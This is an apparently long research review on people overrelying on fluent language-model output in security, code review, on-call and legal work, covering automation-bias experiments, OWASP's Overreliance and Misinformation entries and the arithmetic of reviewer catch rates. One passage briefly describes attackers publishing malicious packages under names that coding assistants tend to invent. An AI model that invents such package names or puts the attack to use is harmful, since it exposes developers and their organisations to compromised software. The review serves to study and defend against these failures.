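# Human Overreliance on Fluent Language-Model Output in Security and Operations Work

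## Human review as a control, and how it can fail

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's wrong output when a reasonable check would have revealed the error. It matters most where people use language models (programs such as ChatGPT or Claude that write text and code on request) for work with real consequences and an employee is supposed to catch the model's mistakes, as in security and operations. Teams in these fields protect an organisation's computer systems and keep them running. They now ask language models whether an alert is a real attack, why a website has gone down, how to repair a faulty program, or what the law requires after a data breach. Some of these models are agents, meaning that they can also act through tools, for instance by running commands on a server.

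The usual safeguard is human review, in which a person must accept, correct or reject the model's output before it takes effect. This can be a strong safeguard because the reviewer can refuse the output, but much depends on what they do in the seconds or minutes before approving it. Fluent text makes the reviewer's job harder because a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one, so the prose gives little warning of errors.

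### Design failures and operating failures

Long before language models, auditors had terms for how a control can fail. A control is a step meant to prevent an error or catch it before it does harm, such as a second signature on a large payment. *AS 2201*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for auditing companies' controls over financial reporting, distinguishes two kinds of deficiency. A deficiency in design exists when a necessary control is missing, or when a control would miss its objective even if everyone carried it out as intended. A deficiency in operation exists when people don't carry out a well-designed control as intended, or when the person performing it lacks the authority or competence to do it well.

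The standard is about misstated accounts, so it applies to AI output only by analogy, but the analogy is fairly close. "Control failure" here means that a control is missing, is badly designed, or is in place but doesn't catch the errors it is meant to catch. Suppose an engineer must approve a model's diagnosis of an outage. If the approval screen shows the diagnosis but hides the system logs, the design is bad, and an attentive engineer will do little better than a careless one. If the logs are one click away and the engineer doesn't open them, the failure is in how the engineer carried out the review.

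Time pressure can make a design failure look like a personal lapse. If the written procedure requires an engineer to read the logs but the workload leaves thirty seconds for each approval, a missed error is better called a design failure, because nobody could follow the procedure at that pace. A manager who sees it as a lapse will remind staff to be careful without changing the workload.

The PCAOB standard also treats lapses of judgment as an inherent limit of any control that depends on human diligence. Safeguards can reduce these lapses but not eliminate them. The standard requires auditors to test a control directly, and does not let them infer that it works from finding no errors in the accounts. Likewise, a team that has had no accidents with its AI tools can't infer that its reviewers are effective, because the model may not yet have made a serious mistake.

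### Where the check sits in four jobs

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Its software raises alerts, for example when someone logs in from an unusual country, and many of them are false alarms. The SOC analyst triages these alerts, deciding which are real, which are urgent and which are safe to close. Closing an alert is a more serious approval than it seems, because the alert may never be reviewed again. A language model can now summarise the evidence and propose a verdict, and the analyst may end up judging the summary instead of the underlying records.

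Programmers submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the change joins the main version. By approving it, the reviewer vouches that the change matches its description and introduces no security hole. If a model wrote both the code and the description, the reviewer may be the first person to read the code closely.

The on-call engineer responds when a live system breaks, at any hour, and must decide on the cause and approve a fix, such as restarting a service or reversing a recent change. A model can supply the diagnosis and the exact command to run. During an outage, both delay and a wrong command are harmful.

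These teams also get legal questions, often without a lawyer to help. After a breach, a security manager may need to know whether the company must tell a regulator, and by when. Whoever answers is approving a statement of law that the organisation will act on. If a model drafts the answer, it may include citations, and checking them means opening the statute or the case, which takes far longer than reading the draft.

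The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, counts security configuration, code deployment and legal decisions among the higher-risk uses of a language model. It advises organisations to require human review of high-impact outputs. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't address how often the reviewer will notice a wrong answer.

### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

The phrase "where a reasonable check would have shown it" limits overreliance to errors that such a check would have caught. An engineer who approves a model's wrong diagnosis without checking it has overrelied, but one who first reads the logs and finds that they support the diagnosis has had bad luck. Underreliance is the opposite error, rejecting or ignoring output that is right. Researchers on automation have long treated the two as a pair. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*,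 used "misuse" for overreliance, and Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, contrasted it with "disuse", meaning using an aid too little.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated aid's output over other evidence. It produces errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, as when a SOC analyst disconnects a healthy server after a model wrongly recommends it. It also produces errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when an analyst overlooks an intrusion that the model's summary left out. Errors of omission are probably harder to notice afterwards.

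*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured both errors in a single experiment. The researchers had 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees prescribe drugs for nine hypothetical patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list included one drug that should not have been prescribed. In a third of the scenarios, the system raised a correct alert about that drug. In another third, it raised no alerts, and the students knew that nothing was checking their work. In the rest, it failed to flag the dangerous drug and raised a false alert about a safe one. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that students should always double-check against a drug reference built into the system.

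With no alerts, the students missed the dangerous drug in 49% of scenarios. Correct alerts cut that to 8%, but when the system failed to flag the drug, they missed it in 78%. Their catch rate, the share of errors that the person stops, was therefore about half when they knew they had no aid and 22% when the aid failed. False alerts also misled the students, who withheld the safe drug in 64% of scenarios, compared with 7% with no alerts.

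The participants were students working on a simulation, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to experienced engineers. The figures also don't show that the aid was a bad idea. At the same miss rates, the alerts would have to fail in nearly six out of ten scenarios before the students missed more dangerous drugs with the aid than without it. An aid can improve results overall and still leave its users much worse at catching the cases it gets wrong.

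### From cockpits and clinics to OWASP's list

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a recent review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea of automation bias to human-factors research in aviation and, later, to work on clinical decision aids. In an earlier review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found automation bias in novices and experts, in individuals and teams, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. They linked it to attention and to the related problem of complacency, in which people monitor an automated task poorly because other tasks compete for their attention. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) screened 13,821 papers for their review, *Automation bias*, and selected 74. They found that trust, experience, workload, task complexity and time constraints all influenced the bias.

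The two reviews don't quite agree about remedies. Goddard and colleagues say that automation bias can be lessened by training, stressing the user's accountability, and having the aid provide information instead of a recommendation. Both reviews can be right if training reduces the bias without removing it. The prescribing experiment gives some support to the more pessimistic view, since its students had clear instructions to verify but still mostly failed to catch the aid's mistakes. In the same experiment, Lyell and colleagues tested the effect of workload by varying the complexity of the cases and interrupting some students partway through, but neither change had a detectable effect on automation bias.

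Most of this research concerns aids that give an alert, a reading or a category, whereas a language model gives paragraphs with reasons. One would expect such output to increase overreliance. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible, but none of the studies it identified had tested it directly.

The idea reached software security through OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks for developers. Its first list for language-model applications ranked "Overreliance" ninth. The entry, *LLM09*, described people or systems trusting a model's authoritative-sounding errors "without oversight or confirmation". In one of its scenarios, a model recommends a code package that doesn't exist, and a developer who trusts the suggestion adds a malicious package to the company's software.

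The 2025 edition gave ninth place to "Misinformation" instead. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* calls overreliance "a related issue" that makes the effects of false output worse. It keeps the package scenario and describes it in more detail, with attackers working out which package names coding assistants tend to invent and then publishing malicious code under those names. The entry now places the fault in the model's false statement rather than in the reader's trust. The first edition's remedies began with monitoring and reviewing outputs, while the 2025 edition begins with ways of making the model more accurate and puts human oversight third, adding that reviewers need training to avoid overreliance. This is a defensible choice for a list that developers use, since they can change the model and have much less say over how carefully anyone reads, although it leaves human review without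 an entry of its own.

OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its LLM Top 10 on 3 August 2026, and Misinformation has climbed to seventh. Its definition is also broader and now covers false or unsupported output credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's analysis, attributes the climb to a change in the ranking method. A vote among practitioners still determines three-quarters of the ranking, but for the first time OWASP based the other quarter on a record of 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, the widest such gap on the list.

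Invicti takes this to mean that teams underestimate the danger of wrong answers, which may well be right. But this is weaker evidence about overreliance in particular, because the category mixes cases where a person believed a wrong answer with cases where no person was involved. OWASP's separate list for AI agents does give misplaced human trust its own entry again, called "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*.

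In its guidance on insecure output handling, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre uses "overreliance" only for people who trust that an answer is accurate, and "insecure output handling" for software that passes a model's output to another system without validating it. If a model writes a database query and the application runs it automatically, there is no human check, and the remedies are technical: validating the query and limiting the application's permissions. If an engineer reads and approves the query, the remedy also has to address the time and evidence the engineer has for the review. An engineer who clicks "approve" without reading falls between the two cases, because the organisation believes it has a human check but the query runs much as it would without one.

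### The arithmetic of a human check

Let *e* be the share of a model's outputs that are wrong, and *d* the catch rate, the share of those wrong outputs that the human check stops. The share of all outputs that are wrong and get through is then

*e*(1 − *d*).

If software passes on all output without review, *d* is zero and every error gets through unless another control stops it. With human review, the result depends on both numbers, which may be related.

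Suppose a team gets 200 answers a day from a model that is wrong 2% of the time, and its reviewers catch 80% of the errors. The team then switches to a better model, which is wrong 1% of the time. The reviewers come to trust it, and their catch rate falls to 30%.

| Invented example, 200 answers a day | Wrong | Caught | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model: 2% wrong, 80% caught | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
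| Better model: 1% wrong, 30% caught | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The better model makes half as many mistakes, but 75% more mistakes get past reviewers. To keep that number from rising, reviewers would still have to catch 60% of the better model's mistakes.

Reviewers cancel out a halving of the model's error rate only if they start missing twice the share of errors they missed before, which can't happen on every team. Teams that used to check well have the most to lose, because a miss rate of 20% can more than double. A miss rate of 60% can't double, so a team that starts there will let fewer errors through with the better model, however careless its reviewers become.

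Growing trust is one reason to expect *d* to fall, and Goddard and colleagues found that trust is one of the influences on automation bias. But *d* could also fall without any change in the reviewers. If improvements to the model eliminate the obvious mistakes first, the remaining ones will be harder to spot, and equally careful reviewers will catch a smaller share of them. The formula doesn't capture this because it treats all errors as equally easy to spot. It also ignores how much harm each error does.

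The team in the example would have trouble noticing its problem, because it can see only the number of errors its reviewers catch. That number drops from 3.2 a day to 0.6, which looks like a fivefold improvement in the model. The PCAOB's rule about directly testing a control applies here. To learn its catch rate, the team needs to give reviewers some answers it already knows are wrong and count how many they catch.

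A high catch rate isn't enough either, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every bad answer. The older model in the example gives 196 right answers a day. If the reviewers wrongly reject 5% of those, they lose about ten good answers to stop roughly three bad ones. That is worthwhile if a bad answer could delete a customer database, but not if it would only waste a few minutes.

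## How often people accept wrong AI advice, and what time pressure changes

In more than a hundred experiments, people have made decisions with an AI system's help, and they often accepted wrong advice. Experimenters can measure how often this happens because they choose the questions and often write the wrong answers themselves. At work, nobody knows exactly how many of a model's wrong answers reviewers miss. The experimental tasks range from logic puzzles to microscope images, so the measured rates apply only roughly to security and operations work. The rates also depend heavily on what the experimenters decide to count.

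### Telling overreliance from justified trust

Someone who agrees with a model 90% of the time may be careless, or may be using a model that is right 90% of the time. Agreeing with a wrong answer doesn't prove that the advice caused the error, since the person might have made the same mistake alone. Many researchers therefore record a person's answer, show them the AI's advice, and then ask for a final answer. The informative cases are those where the person and the AI disagree at first and one of them is right.

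| First answer | AI's advice | Person switches to the advice | Person keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Justified reliance | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Overreliance | Justified self-reliance |

*Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the AI's answer when theirs was wrong and the AI's was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep their own answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. A good reviewer scores high on both, which a single "trust" score can't show. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AI systems at once, also counted how often people ended up with the right answer after an initial disagreement.

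The reported rate of overreliance depends on the denominator. Suppose a person makes 100 decisions with an AI that is wrong on 20 of them. The person's own first answer is right on 10 of those 20, and they switch to the AI's wrong answer on 5 of those 10. Those 5 switches are 50% of the cases where the AI could have misled them, 25% of the AI's errors, and 5% of all decisions. Published figures use all three denominators, so 5% in one study and 50% in another may describe the same behaviour.

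When the answer is a number, people can also move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers measure this with the *weight of advice*:

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

The weight a person gives to advice is how far they move from their own estimate towards the advised one, as a fraction of the distance between the two. If an engineer expects a repair to take 20 minutes, a model predicts 60, and the engineer settles on 40, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the engineer ignored the model, and 1 means the engineer adopted its estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) summarises research showing that people move about 30% of the way towards advice on average, although moving halfway would usually be sensible if the advice is independent and well meant. The weight measures influence, so a high value is a problem only if the advice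 is bad.

Asking participants to answer before they see the AI's advice can change how they treat that advice, because they have already committed to an answer. It also differs from real work, where reviewers usually see the model's answer first. Some experimenters therefore skip this step and compare people who have an AI with people who don't.

### How much wrong advice gets through

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 participants. They used seven puzzles based on the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with an intuitive answer that is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the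 right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short justification either way.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot, which they opened for slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they opened it, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right where it was set to be accurate and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong, including puzzles for which they never opened it.

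People accepted 79.8% of the wrong chatbot answers they looked up, so if those answers had been outputs awaiting approval, the catch rate would have been about 20%. Many of these people would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway, so the chatbot's effect on accuracy was smaller. Accuracy fell by 14 points overall. If the chatbot made no difference to puzzles for which people didn't open it, that works out at about 27 points on the puzzles for which they did. Roughly a quarter of the wrong answers people looked up then replaced a right answer they would otherwise have given.

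Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Confidence didn't fall significantly among people who happened to receive more of the wrong answers. This is a problem for any process that relies on reviewers to speak up when they feel unsure.

Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". That may be what happened, but the experiments recorded people's answers without measuring how closely they scrutinised the chatbot's. Someone who worked through the puzzle, made a mistake and agreed with the chatbot would count as having surrendered. It was also reasonable for participants to expect the chatbot to be right, since nobody had told them about the hidden instructions. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an account of the research from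 the business school where Shaw and Nave work, accepts that deferring can be entirely rational when an AI is more accurate than people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments didn't test whether a chatbot's human-like manner causes the effect.

Pay and feedback can help people reject wrong advice. In the third experiment, with 450 participants, Shaw and Nave paid one group 20 cents for each right answer, along with entry to a $20 lottery, and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42% of the wrong advice they saw, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling the two apart and not just more suspicious, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong advice. An on-call engineer rarely gets feedback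 this good, because a wrong diagnosis may take days to come to light and a wrongly closed alert may never be noticed.

The puzzles don't look much like work, but a larger experiment used a task closer to clerical review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which a large group of experts assess research on AI risks, cites this experiment as evidence of automation bias. It says the 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Both statements are accurate, but they leave out some results that matter to anyone designing a review.

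Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed each participant ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a figure above it labelled "according to the AI", and the participant had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted the errors. They scored the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure. Half of the participants only had to mark the figures they thought were wrong, while the others also had to correct them.

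According to the AI Safety Report, having to enter the right figure made people accept more wrong figures. It also made them reject fewer right ones, so the extra work made people more reluctant to object whether or not the objection was justified. Accuracy was slightly higher with the extra work, at 68% against 66%, but there was no difference in a regression that adjusted for participants' characteristics. A code review tool that requires a written reason for each rejection, but not for an approval, might make reviewers similarly reluctant to reject code.

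The type of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of misspelled or mistyped figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. Some of those misses probably weren't overreliance, because participants may not have known enough to see the problem even with a careful check. In a SOC, a mistyped figure is like an IP address that doesn't match the log, while a rule error is like a summary that quotes every log entry correctly but is wrong about what the attacker was doing.

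Participants spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on correct ones (54 and 55 seconds), so there is little sign that the errors slowed them down. Those whose first three suggestions were all wrong were no more careful afterwards than those whose first three were all correct.

In Beck and colleagues' study, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and scored higher overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures. But more than half of the scored figures were wrong, which favoured the sceptics. They would do much worse with a model that is rarely wrong. The study also measured attitudes in a survey a week earlier, which fewer than half of the participants had taken, and attitudes can't be assigned at random. This evidence doesn't justify staffing a review team with sceptics.

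These experiments measure how many errors people let through. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) instead compares people and AI working together with each working alone. This meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

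That loss comes from people rejecting too many of the AI's right answers, not from overreliance. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. A person who accepted every answer would match the AI's accuracy, so a lower score means the person's changes did more harm than good. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. For every 100 reviews, people changed four more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right. They also accepted many wrong answers, but that could not have lowered their accuracy below the AI's.

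The same researchers' bird-identification task had the opposite result. People alone scored 81%, the AI again scored 73%, and the two together scored 90%. This fits the overall pattern, in which combining the two produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone when people were better than the AI, and a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

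That is a concern for human review, because models have improved greatly since 2023 and more reviewers are now checking output that is better than their own. But the average comes from experiments that mostly scored accuracy or something like it, without weighting errors by the damage they could do, and the results varied widely between experiments. Explanations from the AI, displays of its confidence, and the type of participant made no significant difference.

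### Whether professionals do better

Most engineers would object, with some justice, that results from paid volunteers doing puzzles may not apply to them. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, provide the best support for this objection. They surveyed experiments on AI systems that explain their recommendations and found that nine showed automation bias and four did not.

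All four studies that found no automation bias had experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs. Among the studies that did find it, five used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for short tasks, and gave them decisions they had no stake in and knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more recruited people with relevant expertise but gave them unfamiliar work, such as medical students labelling articles by topic. The other three had experts doing realistic tasks and found much weaker bias. These counts add up to ten, so the survey may have counted one study twice. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that much of the automation bias in the literature comes from participants who have no reason to review the advice properly.

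I̶t is a plausible reading, but thirteen studies can't settle it.

The studies that found more bias also tended to ask for predictions, which are harder than judgments about the present, so task difficulty may explain part of the difference. A study that found no bias may also have been too small to detect it. Parasuraman and Manzey's earlier review found automation bias in both experts and novices. In the meta-analysis, the type of participant made no significant difference, although it measured overall performance rather than overreliance.

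Rosbach and colleagues studied expert pathology staff doing a routine part of their job. More than half had over 15 years' experience, yet in 7% of assessments the staff changed a right answer to a wrong one that matched the AI's. More experienced staff tended to move less towards the AI's advice, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 for each step up in experience (for instance, from 5–10 years to 10–15). But this measure doesn't separate good advice from bad, and the researchers warn that experienced staff may also ignore correct advice.

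For professionals, I would draw the line by task and not by job title.

A SOC analyst who triages login alerts every day has the knowledge and the motive to catch a bad summary of one. When the same analyst drafts a notice to a regulator at midnight, they are closer to the medical students labelling articles, who were skilled but doing someone else's job. An on-call engineer can go from familiar to unfamiliar work within a single shift, when the failing service belongs to another team.

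### When a check is worth its cost

Careless people aren't the only ones who skip checks. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as partly a choice, in which people weigh the cost of checking against the benefit. As a rule for a reviewer, this becomes: check when

*p* × *f* × *L* > *c*.

Here *p* is the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, and *f* is the chance that a check would find the error. *L* is the loss if the error goes undetected, and *c* is the loss from doing the check, including any delay.

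Suppose a model proposes a command, and a wrong command would cost the company $100,000. The engineer believes that the model is wrong 1% of the time, and a proper check would find half of its errors. The check then seems to be worth 0.01 × 0.5 × $100,000, or $500. The engineer should do it on a quiet day, when it takes a few minutes and costs $25, but skip it during an outage, when it delays the repair and costs $3,000.

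Now suppose the model is actually wrong 10% of the time on problems like this one. The check was then worth $5,000, so skipping it to save $3,000 was a mistake. The engineer's false belief did no harm on the quiet day, because the check was worth doing either way, but during the outage it changed the decision. A $3,000 check breaks even at an error rate of 6%, so the engineer only needs to know whether the rate is above or below that.

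A team could easily come to believe from experience that a model is wrong 1% of the time when its real error rate is 10%. If the team's usual quick glance catches only one error in ten, the team will see a mistake in 1% of answers, and checking will seem less worthwhile as a result.

The rule is also a reason to look for a cheaper check before deciding not to check at all. Suppose a two-minute look at one graph costs $200 in delay and would find only a tenth of the errors. At an error rate of 1%, it would save $100 on average, which is less than it costs, but at 10% it would save $1,000. The reviewer's incentives may also differ from the company's. The engineer is blamed immediately for a slow repair, while the loss from a bad command is uncertain and may fall on another team.

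The evidence that people follow this rule is mixed. If they did, raising the loss should make them check more and catch more errors. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people facing higher stakes took longer to decide, but their rates of relative AI reliance and self-reliance didn't change significantly. If anything, they tended to follow wrong advice more often. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus for accuracy and found no meaningful effect, although the bonus was only £0.75 and went only to the top tenth. Shaw and Nave's third experiment did find an improvement, but it combined payment with feedback after each puzzle. The feedback may have corrected people's estimates of *p* by showing them how often the AI was wrong, while the money raised *L*. The experiment can't separate the two effects, but a mistaken estimate of *p* would explain why higher stakes alone do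 so little.

### What time pressure does

By this rule, time pressure should increase overreliance, because each check takes a larger share of the available time and a hurried check finds less. *Offloading Score* (2026), a paper on measuring how much people rely on AI, calls the evidence for this "robust" and lists seven studies. Its own experiment gave programmers either one hour or four to build a web application. But the experiment assumed the effect of time pressure in order to test the measure, so it isn't independent evidence for the effect.

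Rosbach and colleagues describe the evidence on time pressure as mixed. They cite Rice and colleagues (2008), who found that people relied more on automation when time was short, and Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found that they relied on it less. Findings are also mixed on whether time pressure makes people stay too close to the first number they see. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found that time limits made it harder to move away from an AI's prediction of students' performance, while Zong and Guo (2022) found no such effect when consumers judged prices. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, describes earlier work in which people accepted AI recommendations more often when they had more time.

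The pathology experiment tested professionals with and without a time limit. Its 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had only 10 seconds per image for half of the images, with a countdown showing. The estimates came from a real AI, which was very accurate on about half of the images and far off on many of the others.

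The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. To count overreliance, the researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which matters for a type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assessments, the person's estimate was on the correct side of the threshold without the AI but on the wrong side with it, and the AI's estimate was also on the wrong side. In 29, the person's estimate changed from the wrong side to the correct one, and the AI's estimate was also correct.

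Time pressure didn't make people switch to wrong answers more often, since 19 of the 38 wrong switches happened with the countdown and 19 without. It did make people rely on the AI more. The average weight they gave to its estimate rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant change. Wrong switches were also further from the truth, with an average error of 27.8 points under the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but no more frequent.

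The larger errors are weaker evidence than the change in weight. They rest on only 19 cases in each condition, and the errors varied so much that the eight-point gap could easily be chance. The 7% is also uncertain, because estimates of this kind vary a lot and nobody repeated the task without the AI. Some of the 38 switches may have happened only because people gave a different estimate two weeks later. The countdown was also artificial, since pathologists usually feel pressure from the number of cases waiting, not from a clock on each one.

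Shaw and Nave's second experiment had many more participants, 485, but they weren't professionals. About half had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the rest had no time limit. The table compares the two experiments.

| | No time limit | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Shaw and Nave (puzzles, 30 seconds)** | | |
| Right answers without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Followed right advice after opening the chatbot | 80.3% | 67.4% |
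| Followed wrong advice after opening the chatbot | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| **Rosbach and colleagues (pathology, 10 seconds)** | | |
| Wrong switches, as a share of all assessments | 7% | 7% |
| Average weight given to the AI's estimate | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Average error in the wrong switches | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

A time limit did not make people accept wrong advice more often in either experiment, as the change across each row shows. The 7% and the 70-odd per cent aren't comparable with each other, because the 7% is a share of all assessments and the other figure is a share of the wrong advice that people looked at.

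Shaw and Nave also report a result that seems to contradict this. Pooling all three experiments, they found that time pressure roughly tripled the odds of surrender, although the estimate is very uncertain, ranging from barely any increase to nearly tenfold. But this analysis compared people who followed wrong advice with people who rejected it *and* solved the puzzle. Under time pressure, the share who did both fell by about 12 points, to 6%, while the share who rejected the advice but still got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8 points, to 14%. Much of the change was among people who resisted the chatbot but couldn't find the right answer in 30 seconds. This distinction matters for human review because a reviewer who rejects a bad command has stopped it, even without knowing the right one.

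The claim that time pressure increases overreliance looks too strong given this evidence and the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which extra workload had no detectable effect on automation bias. The evidence better supports the claim that people under time pressure do worse at the task itself and may give an AI's answer more weight.

The studies may disagree partly because the quickest option differed between them. In the puzzle experiment, opening a chatbot, asking it a question and reading the reply used up some of the 30-second limit, and people with the limit opened it slightly less often than people without one. The pathologists had the AI's estimate in front of them from the start, so relying on it saved time. No experiment described here tested this explanation directly. If it is right, time pressure should make people more likely to accept wrong answers on approval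 screens, where the model's answer is already displayed and accepting it takes one click.

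## Why fluent and confident wording is believed

A reviewer with little time judges a model's answer mostly by how it reads. That works fairly well with human authors. An engineer who writes two clear, detailed paragraphs about why a database is failing has usually looked at the database, because the detail would be hard to make up, and people who don't know the cause tend to write something shorter and vaguer. So readers learn to treat polish and detail as signs of knowledge. They still respond to these signs when reading a language model's answer, even though a model produces both in seconds whether it is right or wrong, which makes them very weak evidence of knowledge.

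Readers who treat a model's polish as they would a colleague's can underestimate how often the model is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of a colleague's right answers are polished and detailed, but only 20% of the wrong ones are. Polish is then four times as common in right answers, so it should multiply the reader's odds that an answer is right by four. If a model polishes every answer, polish should not change those odds. For a model that is right 90% of the time, they are 9 to 1. A reader who multiplies by four out of habit gets 36 to 1, and so expects errors in fewer than 3% of answers when the real figure is 10%. By the cost-benefit rule for checking, that reader will skip some checks worth doing.

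*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites psychology research in which surface cues swayed people more when they had little time or little knowledge of the subject. Security and operations staff often read model output under these conditions, as when an on-call engineer has to fix another team's broken service quickly and knows little about it.

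### How well readers can tell right answers from wrong

A language model chooses its words by calculating probabilities, so researchers can look up the probability it gave its answer. They call this number the model's confidence, and users usually don't see it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that answers with a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time.

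In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this information reaches the reader. In the first part of the study, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 answered the exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered the trivia questions.

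The researchers in effect scored the estimates by how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%, and the readers' estimates scored 59% or 60%. The models' probabilities contained a fair amount of information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it.

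Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions. This result is weaker because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models were right on only 50% to 63% of the questions, so a reader who expected their usual performance would have been too optimistic. The 59% figure isn't affected, because it compares a right answer with a wrong one regardless of how many there are of each. Most participants weren't experts in the subjects, and when they overruled a model on the exam questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Specialists would presumably do better.

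In the second part, with 179 other people, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. To simulate a model that expresses its uncertainty accurately, they then kept only the readers' estimates for explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. These estimates separated right answers from wrong ones better. The readers' own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply a better one. That is less of a problem for a reviewer, who can reject a doubtful command.

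### Smoothness, confidence and length

People use "fluent" loosely to refer to smooth prose, a confident tone, length, and supporting reasons or citations. Text can have one of these qualities without the others. For example, a model can write a smooth sentence that expresses complete uncertainty.

Of the explanations in this section, the idea that smooth prose makes readers believe a text has the least evidence. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), 100 online participants per experiment read medical questions with answers from doctors or from an AI system. They rated the AI's answers as valid as the doctors', even when the AI's accuracy was low. This fits the idea that smooth prose persuades readers, but the AI's answers also differed from the doctors' in content and length. A proper test would compare a smooth and a clumsy version of the same answer, equally long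 and equally confident, and none of the experiments described here did that. In *CogSLLaM*, Mator, Johnson and colleagues (2026) argue that bullet points and bold type also give text unearned authority. They propose a framework for detecting this but don't test the effect on readers.

The effect of a confident tone is much better established. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 96% of the time when it began with "I am certain it's" and 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". They relied on it more often after the neutral "I would answer it's" (68%) than after "I'm pretty sure it's" (52%), so a mild claim of confidence can make people less likely to rely on an answer than no claim at all.

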